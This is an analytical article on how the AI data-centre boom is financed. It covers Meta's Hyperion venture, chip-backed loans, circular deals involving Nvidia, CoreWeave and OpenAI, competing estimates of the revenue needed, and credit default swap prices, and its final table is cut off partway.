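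People disagree about what the note means. Weil called it a red flag. IFR's *Hyperion irony designed for invisibility now on everyone's radar* says investors should treat it as a sign of a "borderline call", but points out that EY gave an unqualified opinion, meaning it signed off the accounts without reservation. McKenna and deepquarry think "red flag" goes too far. The auditing standard doesn't link these notes to doubtful accounting, and most of them concern ordinary but complicated subjects such as uncertain tax positions.

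They do think this note tells investors more than most. It was new that year and concerns one unusual deal. Such a warning about a single high-profile transaction at a major client is rare, according to the *Journal* text in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. In December 2025 Ella Karafiat, an accounting fellow at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), told a conference that the growth of AI data centres raised difficult questions about consolidation and leases. The note is good evidence that Meta's decision was a close one, but it does little to show that the decision was wrong.

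IFR also identified a problem for the bondholders. Many of them presumably bought the bonds because they saw Meta as the real borrower, but Meta has had to state formally that it lacks the power to direct the venture's most important activities in order to keep the debt off its books.

### Did the deal conceal anything?

The senators wrote that the arrangement "conceals the company's true financial condition" and lets Meta borrow more than it otherwise could. As evidence, they pointed out that Meta sought to raise up to $30 billion from ordinary bonds days later.

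That timing does little to support the senators' case. Meta had announced the joint venture in a press release nine days before news of the bond sale, so the buyers could have known about it. The release mentioned the guarantee but not its size. Meta's later accounts give the size, the rent and the maximum loss in one note. Investors can work out roughly what Meta has promised from that note, but many people compare companies by the debt on their balance sheets, which makes Meta appear to owe less than it effectively does. The senators therefore have a point, but "conceals" is too strong a word for information that Meta publishes every three months.

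Hyperion is also not a very good example of debt that might go unpaid. Meta held about $81 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of March 2026, and made a profit of $26.8 billion in the first quarter. It could pay the whole guarantee and keep operating. The same contracts would be far more worrying with a weaker tenant, because a guarantee is only useful if the company that gives it can pay.

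### Loans secured on chips

Neoclouds do not have Meta's profits to reassure lenders, so they often borrow against their chips. The borrower usually puts the chips and the customers' rental contracts into an SPV. If the borrower defaults, the lender can take both.

A chip is unusual collateral because it is almost certain to lose value, and nobody knows how fast. In January the senators noted that AI companies claim their best chips last up to six years, while many observers suspect the chips' life is much shorter. The following example shows why lenders care. A neocloud buys chips for $100 million, borrows $80 million of that, and repays $16 million of the loan each year. All figures are in millions of dollars.

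| End of year | Loan still owed | Chips' value if they lose value evenly over six years | Chips' value if they lose 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 83 | 60 |
| 2 | 48 | 67 | 36 |
| 3 | 32 | 50 | 22 |
| 4 | 16 | 33 | 13 |

If the chips last six years, the lender can always sell them for more than it is still owed. If they lose 40% of their value each year, they are worth less than the remaining loan from the first year to the fourth. A lender who seized them after two years would lose a quarter of what it was still owed. The loss would probably be larger, because a neocloud is most likely to fail when other neoclouds are failing and selling their chips.

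In one respect these loans are safer than the mortgages that failed in 2008. Many of those mortgages made sense only if house prices kept rising, whereas a chip lender expects the collateral to lose value and so demands quick repayment. The value of the chips hardly matters while the customer keeps paying rent. A neocloud with a five-year contract from Microsoft can probably repay its loan even if the chips are nearly worthless by the end. If the customer is a start-up that depends on its next round of investment, both the rent and the value of the chips are doubtful.

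Some lenders are also protected by guarantees of what specialised chips will be worth in future. The commitments that the Fed counted for seven large technology companies include such guarantees, according to Mint's *AI stocks face correction risk as US Fed flags Big Tech debt* (2026). A guarantee moves the risk from the lender to a richer company, but if that company also sells chips, it would have to pay out just as its own sales were falling.

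### Securities backed by data-centre rent

Once a data centre is finished and has tenants, its owner can raise money against the rent. The owner moves the building and leases into a special purpose vehicle (SPV), which sells asset-backed securities to investors and uses the rent to pay them. In a similar deal, investors have a claim on a mortgage over the building.

Like developers' debt, these securities usually come in slices. Say a group of data centres brings in $100 million a year after running costs. Investors in the senior slice are due $60 million, those in the junior slice are due $20 million, and the owner keeps the other $20 million. If tenants who paid $30 million leave, $70 million remains. The senior investors still get their $60 million, the junior investors get $10 million, and the owner gets nothing.

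Data-centre securities look more like 2008 than any other structure in this market. The safer slices of mortgage securities seemed secure before the crash because thousands of households were unlikely to default at once, but when house prices fell across the country, far more defaulted than the models had allowed for. Data-centre securities depend on far fewer tenants, all affected by demand for computing. Investors can check a few large companies more easily than thousands of homeowners, but losing one tenant can do a lot of damage. If the leases end before the securities are due for repayment, investors also face the risk that tenants won't renew.

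The amounts look modest, though. In the senators' January projections, these securities fill less than a tenth of the funding gap.

### How money goes round in a circle

Circular financing is an arrangement in which a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Warren's letter describes a chain involving Nvidia, CoreWeave and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT:

- Nvidia owns a significant stake in CoreWeave.
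- CoreWeave combines money from investors with money from lenders, and fills its data centres exclusively with Nvidia's chips.
- OpenAI has agreed to pay CoreWeave $22 billion for computing power. As part of the arrangement it received $350 million of CoreWeave's shares.
- Nvidia has promised to pay for computing power that CoreWeave cannot sell to others, until 2032. The order was worth $6.3 billion when the companies signed it.

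The senators argue that such chains can hide how much real demand there is and create an "illusion of growth". Suppose, for example, that a chip maker invests $1 billion in a neocloud, which borrows another $2 billion and spends all $3 billion on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $3 billion of sales. It does not report the $1 billion as a cost, because it now owns shares that are supposedly worth that much. Yet its own investment paid for a third of the sales and lenders paid for the rest, before any end user had bought anything.

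This is legal and not necessarily foolish. The neocloud now has $3 billion of working chips. If enough customers pay to use them, the lenders get their money back and the shares may be worth far more than $1 billion. Otherwise, the chip maker loses its investment and its next order, and the lenders lose most of their $2 billion.

Some links in the CoreWeave chain deserve more suspicion than others. The shares that OpenAI received were worth less than 2% of what it agreed to spend, which is too little to have been a bribe to become a customer. Nvidia's promise to pay for unsold computing power matters more. It reassures CoreWeave's lenders, but it could also make CoreWeave look busy after outside customers have left. Meta has made a similar promise to a cloud company that it does not name, and may have to buy up to $14.72 billion of computing power over five years, less whatever the cloud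 company sells to others.

### The IMF's 14 deals

The 14 circular deals in the IMF's October 2026 *Global Financial Stability Report* involved about $300 billion of equity as well as the $650 billion of debt, according to Financial Express' *$650 bn in debt, $1.4 tn in future revenue* (2026). Most of the equity came from hyperscalers investing in financially weaker AI companies. The AI companies promised to buy $1.4 trillion of chips and computing services.

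These three numbers are of different kinds, so adding them would be a mistake. The $1.4 trillion is what the AI companies have said they will spend. Tom's Hardware's *AI sector wipeout risks global financial contagion, IMF report warns* describes it as revenue, but no one has received it as income. Whether the companies can spend that much depends on their future customers and investors.

The technology giants' equity investments would cover only about a fifth of the purchases the AI companies have promised, even if the AI companies spent all of the money with their investors. The other four-fifths has to come from lenders, new investors or paying customers, so the popular view that the technology giants simply pay for their own products is mostly wrong. This partly answers the charge that the demand is fake. It also strengthens Warren's argument about debt, because lenders are providing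 more than twice as much money as the technology giants. About $320 billion of the debt is associated with the AI companies that received the investments, including debt guaranteed by their investors and off-balance-sheet debt.

The Fed's figure for circular equity, at over $100 billion, is lower than the IMF's. The two can both be right, since the Fed's figure is a minimum and may cover fewer kinds of deal, while the IMF's may include money that investors have promised but not yet paid. The Fed's figure is probably the better starting point for estimating how much cash has already circulated through these deals.

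The IMF's main concern is what it calls wrong-way risk. In a circular deal, an investor's losses come at the same time, so it can't rely on income from one source to cover a loss from another. If a hyperscaler owns shares in an AI company, has guaranteed some of its loans and counts it as a major customer, that company's failure would wipe out the shares, trigger the guarantee and end the sales. A bank takes a similar risk when it accepts a borrower's own shares as security for a loan. The danger is greater because the commitments are concentrated in a handful of AI companies.

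The IMF has become more worried about circular financing during 2026. In April it thought that AI investment might slow if a war continued, which would hurt firms dependent on circular financing, but it called the effect on financial stability "modest currently". By October it listed circular financing among the things that could worsen a fall in AI investment. It still did not predict a crisis, and it judged that the companies providing the money were generally sound.

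### Supplier finance before AI

Suppliers have for centuries helped customers pay for their products. Carmakers, for example, lend people money to buy cars, and this causes little alarm. Critics worry about cases like the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, when Lucent, a large American maker of telephone equipment, lent billions of dollars to new phone and internet companies to buy its products. Many of these companies went bankrupt, and Lucent lost both the loans and the customers, which is an example of wrong-way risk. Lucent came close to failing as a result.

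Ramzanali accepts that suppliers have long lent to their customers, but thinks that suppliers buying shares in their customers on this scale is new. That seems right, though it is not obvious that buying shares is more dangerous than lending. A customer that borrowed from Lucent had to repay on fixed dates and could default. A customer that sells shares to Nvidia does not have to repay the money, so Nvidia's investment cannot push it into bankruptcy. If the customer fails, Nvidia takes the loss before the lenders do. But investment from a famous supplier also makes lenders more willing to lend to the customer, which can default on those loans just as Lucent's customers did.

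Schroeder reports that the Fed found circular financing could allow the largest companies to absorb losses in a downturn and so protect the rest of the financial system. But the Fed also found that those companies' exposure could be "substantially larger" than their balance sheets show. For a company as rich as Microsoft or Alphabet, absorbing the losses of one failed AI start-up would be painful but probably manageable. The arrangement would offer less protection if several start-ups failed at once, or if the supplier had also borrowed heavily.

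### Secrecy, fraud and the Enron comparison

Outsiders can learn a lot about Hyperion because the companies involved must publish accounts. With a private loan to a private developer, they may not even know what the lender can seize or whether a third company has guaranteed the loan. Warren's complaint about hidden risk is much stronger for these private deals than for the one she used as her main example. The IMF has recommended more openness about the financial links between AI companies, which suggests that it cannot see all of them either.

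Keeping loan terms private is normal and legal. Companies do not want competitors to know what they pay, and a fund's own investors may get more information than the public does.

Critics who suspect something worse than secrecy often mention Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron’s Footsteps?* (2026) makes the comparison in its headline, and Ramzanali notes that Enron commonly used SPVs. Weil has some authority here because he was among the first journalists to question Enron's accounts, in 2000.

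Like Meta, Enron used separate entities to keep debt off its balance sheet and made promises to support them. But Enron's chief financial officer secretly profited from some of the entities while running them, and several depended on Enron's own shares for their value. Enron used them to report profits it had not made, and its published notes were too vague for readers to see what it was doing. At Hyperion, an independent firm owns 80% of the venture, and Meta has published the most it could lose. American standard-setters also tightened the test for consolidation after Enron's collapse, and Meta had to apply the stricter version.

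EY's approval is not conclusive, since Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, also approved its accounts. Evidence of false profits and undisclosed side agreements exposed Enron as a fraud. Similar evidence about AI deals would most likely come from the private loans, where a lender may have to make its own estimate of what two-year-old chips are worth and few outsiders can check it.

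## Will AI revenue be large enough to repay the debt?

Lenders to AI companies will get their money back only if customers eventually pay enough for AI, or if the borrowers have other income. Warren said in her speech that the industry had earned $20 billion in 2025 and would need roughly $2 trillion a year by 2030 "just to break even". The $20 billion figure was too low for the whole industry, and OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn more than that in a quarter. The $2 trillion figure is not a break-even figure, although several later estimates of the revenue needed are at least as high. Most of these estimates are of the revenue needed to satisfy investors, which is much more than the amount needed to repay lenders.

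### Where the $2 trillion comes from

The consulting firm Bain & Company published the figure in September 2025. The calculation, in Bain's *How Can We Meet AI’s Insatiable Demand for Compute Power?* (2025), has three steps:

1. AI's demand for computing had grown more than twice as fast as Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. If that continued, the world would need 200 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2030.
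2. Building the data centres would cost about $500 billion a year.
3. Cloud companies can sustain only so much capital expenditure for each dollar of revenue. Bain used a ratio of one to four, so $500 billion of spending goes with $2 trillion of revenue.

The $2 trillion is therefore the revenue at which cloud companies could spend $500 billion a year and make a normal profit, so they could earn less and still break even. Bain's press release, *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025), refers to the revenue required to "profitably fund" the data centres. Warren's version is closer to Rai's Bloomberg article, *AI's $800 billion revenue shortfall threatens industry growth, says Bain* (2025), which gives the $2 trillion simply as what AI companies need to fund their computing power.

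Some of the money could also come from sources other than new AI products. Bain imagined that businesses moved everything they spend on their own computer systems to the cloud and reinvested their savings from using AI in sales, marketing, customer support and research. Those budgets and savings would provide $1.2 trillion, leaving a gap of $800 billion. Comparing $20 billion of AI sales with a total that includes ordinary cloud computing makes the gap look wider than it is.

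But Bain's spending assumption is already out of date, which strengthens Warren's argument. The credit rating agency Moody's expects hyperscalers to spend about $785 billion in 2026 and nearly $1 trillion in 2027, according to The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question behind the AI trade*. At Bain's ratio, $1 trillion of spending would require $4 trillion of revenue.

### Why other estimates are so different

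JPMorgan's figure was much lower. The bank estimated in November 2025 that $650 billion a year in revenue would give investors a 10% return on about $5 trillion of AI investment. J.P. Morgan Asset Management says this equals $35 a month from every iPhone user, and calls it possibly feasible but "a high bar".

JPMorgan's figure is low partly because it spreads the return over a long time. $650 billion is 13% of $5 trillion, so even if data centres cost nothing to run, investors would have to collect that much each year for more than 15 years to earn 10% a year. If the data centres earned money for only six years, investors would need about $1.15 trillion a year for the same return.

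Gartner, a technology research firm, is much gloomier. In October 2026 it estimated that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of total revenue through 2030 to cover their announced capital expenditure and financing costs and earn a 12% return, according to IT-Online's *$3,5trn of AI infrastructure spend risks being exposed to impairment* (2026). Gartner expects AI data centres to bring in at most $3.6 trillion, so more than $3.5 trillion of the investment could be exposed to write-downs, in which a company lowers the value of an asset in its accounts.

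The 2030 deadline makes Gartner's test hard to pass. Chips installed in 2030 will have had only months to earn money by the end of that year, yet the calculation seems to include their full cost. Gartner thinks owners might still reach the 12% return, but not until the end of 2032 at the earliest, two years after the deadline.

David Cahn (2026), an investor at the venture capital firm Sequoia, uses a simpler method in *AI's $1.5T Question*. He takes the yearly pace of Nvidia's data-centre sales and doubles it to include buildings and other equipment, then doubles it again so that cloud companies and AI companies can keep a 50% margin between them. The result is $1.5 trillion, which customers must pay over the whole life of one year's equipment, not each year. For all the equipment bought since ChatGPT's launch in 2022, the total is about $3 trillion.

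Cahn's estimate can still be compared with the annual ones if we assume that companies buy the same amount of equipment every year and that it lasts five years. Each year's purchases must then bring in $300 billion a year, and five years' worth will be in use at once, so total revenue must be $1.5 trillion a year, which is fairly close to Bain's estimate. The total is the same if the equipment lasts six years, because each year's purchases have to bring in less per year but six years' worth will be in use at once.

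The Business Times article, written by a venture capital investor, estimates that by the early 2030s the industry would need $3 trillion of revenue a year to earn an operating margin of 25%. It assumes $750 billion of AI spending a year and servers that last six years, so depreciation (the yearly charge for wear and ageing) would by then reach $750 billion a year. Power, staff and other costs at Amazon's cloud business are about twice its depreciation. At that ratio, the industry's total costs would be $2.25 trillion a year.

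The economists Jared Bernstein, who chaired Joe Biden's Council of Economic Advisers, and Ryan Cummings published a fuller calculation in *AI Companies Are In a Race Against Time*, on the newsletter econjared. They found that Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Oracle and SpaceX had spent about $1.2 trillion on AI since 2024 and earned $277 billion from it. They used a discounted cash-flow model, which gives income less weight the longer investors must wait for it, to estimate how much the companies need to earn. If the six spend $5.7 trillion between 2026 and 2030, as forecast, they will need to earn between $13.1 trillion and $18.7 trillion from AI over ten years. The lower figure is roughly what all their businesses earned in the past ten years.

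| Estimate | Revenue needed | Period | Assumption that matters most |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan, in J.P. Morgan Asset Management | $650 billion | each year | data centres earn money for many years |
| Bain | $2 trillion | each year by 2030 | cloud companies keep their usual ratio of spending to revenue |
| Cahn | $1.5 trillion | life of one year's equipment | half of revenue covers the equipment |
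| The Business Times | $3 trillion | each year by the early 2030s | other costs are twice depreciation |
| Gartner, in IT-Online | $8.5 trillion | total through 2030 | investors get a 12% return by 2030 |
| econjared | $13.1–18.7 trillion | total over ten years | chips earn money for five or six years |

Bernstein and Cummings later reported on econjared, in *A Budding Consensus on AI Revenues*, that several independent estimates of the revenue needed had converged on $2.4 trillion to $3 trillion a year by 2030. Their agreement is some evidence for that range, but the forecasters probably started from similar spending plans. If the companies cut those plans, the revenue they need will fall too.

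Warren's $2 trillion is therefore a reasonable figure for what investors need, and perhaps a low one, but she was wrong to call it break-even. Her January letter, on the Senate Banking Committee's website, had quoted an analyst's actual break-even estimate of $320 billion to $480 billion to recover what companies were spending in 2025.

### How much did AI earn in 2025?

The same letter put AI companies' likely 2025 revenue at about $60 billion, three times the figure Warren used in April. According to the letter, OpenAI alone expected $20 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year). In March, Ramzanali had put actual 2025 revenue at $13 billion for OpenAI and $4 billion for Anthropic.

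Warren did not say in her speech where the $20 billion figure came from. She may have rounded up the revenue of the two companies, or mistaken OpenAI's annualised figure for the whole industry's. Either way, the number leaves out what Microsoft, Google, Amazon and many smaller companies earned from AI.

Later disclosures confirm Ramzanali's figures. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's audited accounts, made public through the journalist Ed Zitron, show revenue of $13.07 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. The two companies' combined revenue was $17.7 billion.

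The industry was earning $60 billion, not $20 billion, which is 3% of Bain's target rather than 1%. Revenue was still far below the target, so the error does not undermine Warren's argument about 2025. The figure was also soon out of date, which matters more.

### Revenue in 2026

Anthropic had to publish detailed accounts before it went public in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from what it told investors and what reporters learned.

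| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Actual revenue, 2025 | $13.07 billion | $4.59 billion |
| Actual revenue, April to June 2026 | about $6.7 billion | $11.56 billion |
| Actual revenue, July to September 2026 | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| Operating loss, July to September 2026 | $10.9 billion (adjusted) | $0.57 billion |
| Latest annualised revenue | about $50 billion (end of November) | over $65 billion (end of July) |

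Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.24 billion, about 13 times as much as a year earlier, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). Its net loss for those months was $104 billion, but that figure is a poor measure of its ability to pay its bills. Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, attributes $94.3 billion of the loss to changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. Convertible notes are loans that investors can exchange for shares. When the company becomes more valuable, so do the notes, and it must record the increase as a loss even though it has paid nothing. The operating loss, which excludes such items, was $1.26 billion.

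Anthropic's revenue has also grown relative to its computing bill. In 2025 it brought in about 63 cents in revenue for each dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure. In the third quarter of 2026 it brought in $1.70 for each dollar, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026).

OpenAI's losses are much larger. Jin reported in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that the company lost $1.09 for each dollar of revenue in the third quarter, down from $1.50 in the second. Its total loss still grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Bernstein and Cummings, writing on econjared, found that OpenAI and Anthropic each lost more than $1.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025, over twice as much as Uber in 2016 and over five times as much as Amazon in 1999.

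Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* cautions that OpenAI and Anthropic count revenue differently, so Anthropic's lead is uncertain. Their combined revenue was still roughly $27 billion in three months, more than Warren's figure for the whole industry in all of 2025.

Growth has slowed at both companies. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own target, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). OpenAI's figure combines revenue from active subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, so a poor month quickly lowers it.

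Anthropic's quarterly revenue growth fell from more than 140% to 47%, and growth may have slowed even more sharply within the quarter. At the end of July its annualised revenue was over $65 billion, or about $5.4 billion a month, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic races towards $100 billion revenue pace as potential November IPO approaches* (2026). If it earned that much in July, it averaged about $5.8 billion a month in August and September. In September, people familiar with its finances still expected annualised revenue to exceed $100 billion by the end of the year. Investors have since cut their forecasts to about $74 billion, PYMNTS reports. That figure is presumably annualised too, since Anthropic made $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and could hardly reach $74 billion for the full year.

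Slower growth matters because these companies have promised to buy so much computing power. OpenAI's commitments total about $750 billion by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's total $895.4 billion. A draft of Anthropic's prospectus had put its commitments at $518 billion over about ten years, roughly 80% of which it could not cancel, according to Big Technology's *Anthropic’s IPO and Our Collective Leap Of Faith* (2026). If the $895.4 billion also covers ten years, it averages about $90 billion a year, while Anthropic was earning at a pace of $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that it will need $1 trillion of annual revenue within a few years to stay ahead of its spending, according to The Business Times' *The trillion-dollar question hanging over AI*.

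### Is AI really 17 times the dot-com bubble?

Warren repeated the claim that the AI bubble is 17 times as big as the dot-com bubble, and said it is four times as big as the housing bubble of the 2000s. Both figures come from a note by Julien Garran. According to a note in Ramzanali's paper, Garran was comparing the "Wicksellian deficit", named after the Swedish economist Knut Wicksell, rather than share prices, debt or spending on data centres.

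Wicksell argued that when borrowing is too cheap, companies invest in projects that are not worth their cost. In Garran's version, the right interest rate for the average company is about two percentage points above the growth rate of nominal GDP, the economy's output before adjusting for inflation. If nominal GDP grows by 5% a year, companies should pay about 7%. If they can borrow at 4%, they will invest in projects that return 5% or 6%. Garran counts that investment as misallocated, adds it up as a share of GDP, and compares the total with those for earlier booms.

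The main reason to doubt the comparison is that the total includes housing, offices, venture capital and NFTs (digital collectibles) as well as AI. Inflation also distorts the total. Nominal GDP grew by around 10% in 2021 because prices were rising and the economy was recovering from the pandemic, while many companies could borrow at 3%. Under Garran's rule, that gap counts as a huge subsidy to bad investment, even though ChatGPT did not yet exist.

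More direct comparisons give much smaller results. Ramzanali cites a calculation that total AI investment was approaching that of the telecoms companies in the dot-com years, and in November Barr said that the hyperscalers had not yet overtaken them. Both comparisons still give plenty of reason to worry, but neither is close to 17 times, and Warren's case would be stronger without that number.

### How much income does a lender need?

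A lender cares whether the borrower has enough cash each year to make its payments. Suppose that a company builds a data centre for $10 billion. It borrows $8 billion at 9% interest and repays the loan in five equal yearly instalments. Each instalment is

$8 billion × 0.09 ÷ (1 − 1.09⁻⁵) ≈ $2.057 billion.

If the data centre brings in $2.5 billion a year after running costs, it covers the instalment 1.22 times. If that cash flow falls by 20%, to $2 billion, the company is about $57 million short and must find the money elsewhere or default.

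A fairly small fall in sales can cause that shortfall. If the data centre has revenue of $3.5 billion and running costs of $1 billion, a 14% fall in revenue with no change in costs would cut cash flow by 20%. Many real projects could withstand only a smaller fall because they borrow more. Loans for data centres average more than 85% of the building cost, and some exceed 90%, according to Fortune (2026). With a 90% loan on the same terms, cash flow would cover the instalment only 1.08 times.

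But repaying the debt takes less revenue than giving investors a decent return. In the original example, the owner has about $440 million left each year after paying the lender. Over five years that is $2.2 billion, barely more than the $2 billion the owner put in. The lender does well, but the owner makes a decent return only if the data centre is still valuable in the sixth year.

The same is true of the industry as a whole. Repaying the $1.1 trillion of public AI debt with interest would take about $150 billion a year over ten years at 6%, or about $280 billion a year on the terms in the example. Both sums are far below $2 trillion. They leave out private loans, future borrowing and lease payments, and companies must pay their running costs first. But JPMorgan expects the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to pass $900 billion by 2027, according to Fortune. The hyperscalers could therefore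 repay every lender even if AI earned far less than shareholders hoped, but a company with only AI income might not be able to.

### How long will the chips earn money?

Whether AI revenue can repay the debt depends heavily on the chips. econjared's model assumes that 60% of AI capital expenditure goes to equipment and 40% to buildings. Most companies expect the equipment to earn money for five or six years, while accountants usually spread the cost of a building over 39 years.

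On those assumptions, the $10 billion data centre contains $6 billion of equipment. Yearly depreciation on the equipment and the building is about $1.1 billion if the owner assumes the equipment will last six years, and about $2.1 billion if it assumes three. In the first year, when the owner also pays $720 million of interest, it reports a profit of about $680 million under the six-year assumption and a loss of about $320 million under the three-year one. The owner has the same amount of cash in both cases, so investors can't judge an AI company's profits without knowing how long it assumes its equipment will last.

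The main danger for a lender is that the chips stop earning money. Old chips usually still work, but newer ones do more calculations with the same electricity, so customers will not pay much for an old chip if they can rent a new one. If the customers in the example left after three years, the owner would still owe about $3.6 billion.

When computing power is scarce, customers who cannot get the newest chips will pay for older ones, which can keep earning after the loan is repaid. Gartner doubts that this will save most of the smaller companies. It expects spending on rented AI computing to grow from $66 billion in 2027 to $174 billion in 2030, too slowly for most providers to recover their investment before a new generation of chips replaces the current one. It predicts that more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030, though richer companies will presumably buy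 some of those before they fail.

### Do falling prices help or hurt?

AI companies usually charge business customers by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. The average price has fallen from about $17 per million tokens to about $2, according to InvestorPlace's *The AI Capex Bear Case Just Lost Its Best Argument* (2026). Customers must now use eight or nine times as many tokens to spend as much as before.

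Optimists expect customers to use far more AI as it gets cheaper. The Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who studied coal, is the observation that total consumption of a resource can rise when it becomes cheaper to use. If the price of a task halves and customers buy three times as many tasks, revenue rises by 50%. If they buy only 50% more, revenue falls by a quarter. Newer models also work through problems at length, so a single task can use many more tokens than it once did.

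There is evidence for both outcomes. Revenue grew very quickly while prices fell, which suggests that customers have responded strongly to lower prices so far. But Jin reports that OpenAI cut the prices of its latest models to win customers from Anthropic, and its annualised revenue then stopped growing. The *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Hindustan Times attributes the stall largely to a disappointing model, so the price cuts may not be the cause.

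Customers are also looking for cheaper options. Begeek's *IA, puces, cash-flow* (2026) describes organisations switching to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It also quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company's latest model used tokens 54% more efficiently for coding. According to Big Technology, businesses whose AI bills ran out of control are now cutting back, often by using ordinary models for routine work.

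These changes hurt AI developers more directly than they hurt the owners of data centres. A bank that switches from Claude to an open-weight model pays Anthropic less, but the new model still has to run on somebody's chips. A data centre owner loses if the bank now needs less computing in total, or if Anthropic can no longer afford the capacity it ordered. Cheaper computing also doesn't reduce old loans, so a company that borrowed to buy chips in 2025 must pay the same instalments in 2028 while competing with chips that do the same work at lower cost.

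### The case that demand will catch up

The optimists' best evidence is how fast revenue is growing. A 2026 report by the research group Exponential View, cited by the investor newsletter InvestorPlace, put the annualised revenue of generative AI outside China at $175 billion, excluding chip sales and any extra advertising that AI helps companies sell. Revenue had been growing by about 35% a quarter, a rate that would more than triple it in a year.

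At that pace, revenue would reach $2 trillion in about two years, but it doesn't need to grow nearly that fast. Revenue would have to grow by about 34% a year to go from $175 billion in mid-2026 to JPMorgan's $650 billion by the end of 2030, by about 72% a year to reach Bain's $2 trillion, and by about 88% a year to reach $3 trillion. The lowest target looks well within reach. The higher ones would require several more years of growth that few industries of this size have ever managed, and the recent slowdown at OpenAI and Anthropic makes them less likely.

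Exponential View also found that hyperscalers and neoclouds now earn $1.19 from AI for each dollar of depreciation on their AI infrastructure. A year earlier, they earned less than a dollar. But depreciation is only part of the cost. If their other costs were twice as large as depreciation, as at Amazon's cloud business, the companies would need $3 for each dollar of depreciation to cover their costs, and $4 to make a 25% margin. AI data centres may need less than that, because chips make up more of their cost. But if the chips wore out sooner than their owners assume, depreciation would be higher and the companies would be much further from covering their costs.

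Many in the industry think revenue is low because there are too few data centres, not too few customers. Dylan Patel, the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, told Kantrowitz in *Can AI Keep Growing Exponentially?* that demand for computing still exceeds supply. Matt Murphy of Menlo Ventures, an early investor in Anthropic, argues that the market could keep growing even if progress in the best models slowed by 20% or 30%, because existing models are good enough for programming, document work and much else. Menlo's stake in Anthropic is worth about $14 billion, according to Inc. Russia, so Murphy has a strong financial interest in that growth.

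A shortage of computing power is good evidence of demand, but it does not show that buyers earn enough from that computing power to cover its cost. OpenAI, one of the biggest buyers, still loses more than a dollar for each dollar it earns, so its investors, rather than its customers, pay for part of the computing it uses.

Patel and a colleague, Jordan Nanos, also think sceptics define the market too narrowly. Large companies spend roughly $1,000 to $3,500 a year on software for each employee, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. If AI could only replace software, $2 trillion a year would be very hard to reach. But Patel expects AI to move income from workers to the owners of capital, and companies spend many times more on wages than on software. An AI system that did a tenth of the work of an employee earning $80,000 could be worth $8,000 a year to the employer. This is probably the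 strongest reason to think the largest estimates are attainable.

Some borrowers say they have already secured the income they need. After Gartner's forecast, CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, told staff that the company's order backlog was more than enough to support its debts, according to Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Tumble* (2026). But some of those orders come from OpenAI, which may not be able to pay for them if its losses continue.

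Even Gartner's analysts disagree. Early in 2026, John-David Lovelock said there was "not a problem with the revenue that's going to flow into AI", according to Channel Dive, although he expected some AI companies to fail. Gartner's gloomy October forecast also assumes very fast growth. If AI revenue is about $175 billion in 2026, it would have to grow by roughly 75% a year to total $3.6 trillion over 2026 to 2030.

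The disagreement is therefore largely about timing. Cummings, one of the sceptics, expects "trillions of dollars of profits" in AI eventually, but not soon enough to justify the investments. Cahn, too, sees a clearer path to profit than in 2023, thanks to AI coding tools, but thinks the industry needs another breakthrough on that scale. But a neocloud with a five-year loan has to repay it on schedule or borrow more, and it may need to borrow just when lenders have lost confidence in AI.

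## Which borrowers are already under strain?

Lenders lost confidence in some AI companies in October 2026, and CoreWeave suffered first, much as Warren and her colleagues had predicted in January. By late November its bonds were selling for 75 to 81 cents on the dollar. Investors were also demanding far more to lend to Oracle than to other hyperscalers. Warren's "first big stumble" has so far been a fall in prices. As of 4 December, no large AI borrower was known to have missed a debt payment or gone bankrupt.

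### How to read a credit default swap

A credit default swap is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. On 25 November, five-year swaps on CoreWeave's debt cost 1,314 basis points, or 13.14% of the insured amount, per year, according to Aktiencheck's *Die Aktien feiern, der Kreditmarkt warnt*. Insuring $10 million of the debt therefore cost about $1.3 million a year.

Working out the implied chance of default also requires a guess at how much lenders would lose. Traders usually assume that they would recover 40% and lose 60%. A premium of 13.14% a year then implies a default rate of about 13.14% ÷ 0.6 ≈ 22% a year, and the chance of a default within five years is roughly

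1 − e^(−5 × 0.1314 ÷ 0.6) ≈ 67%.

The table applies the same calculation to other companies. The SoftBank price is from Aktiencheck's *Oracle Anleihen*, Oracle's from CNA's *Oracle's five-year CDS widens to new peak, bond yield hits record high*, Nvidia's from UA.News' *CoreWeave bond yield exceeds 16%*, and Microsoft's from the January letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website.

| Borrower | Swap price (basis points) | Date | Yearly cost of insuring $10 million | Implied chance of default in five years |
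|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | 1,314 | 25 November 2026 | $1,314,000 | 67% |
| SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI | 501 | 25 November 2026 | $501,000 | 34% |
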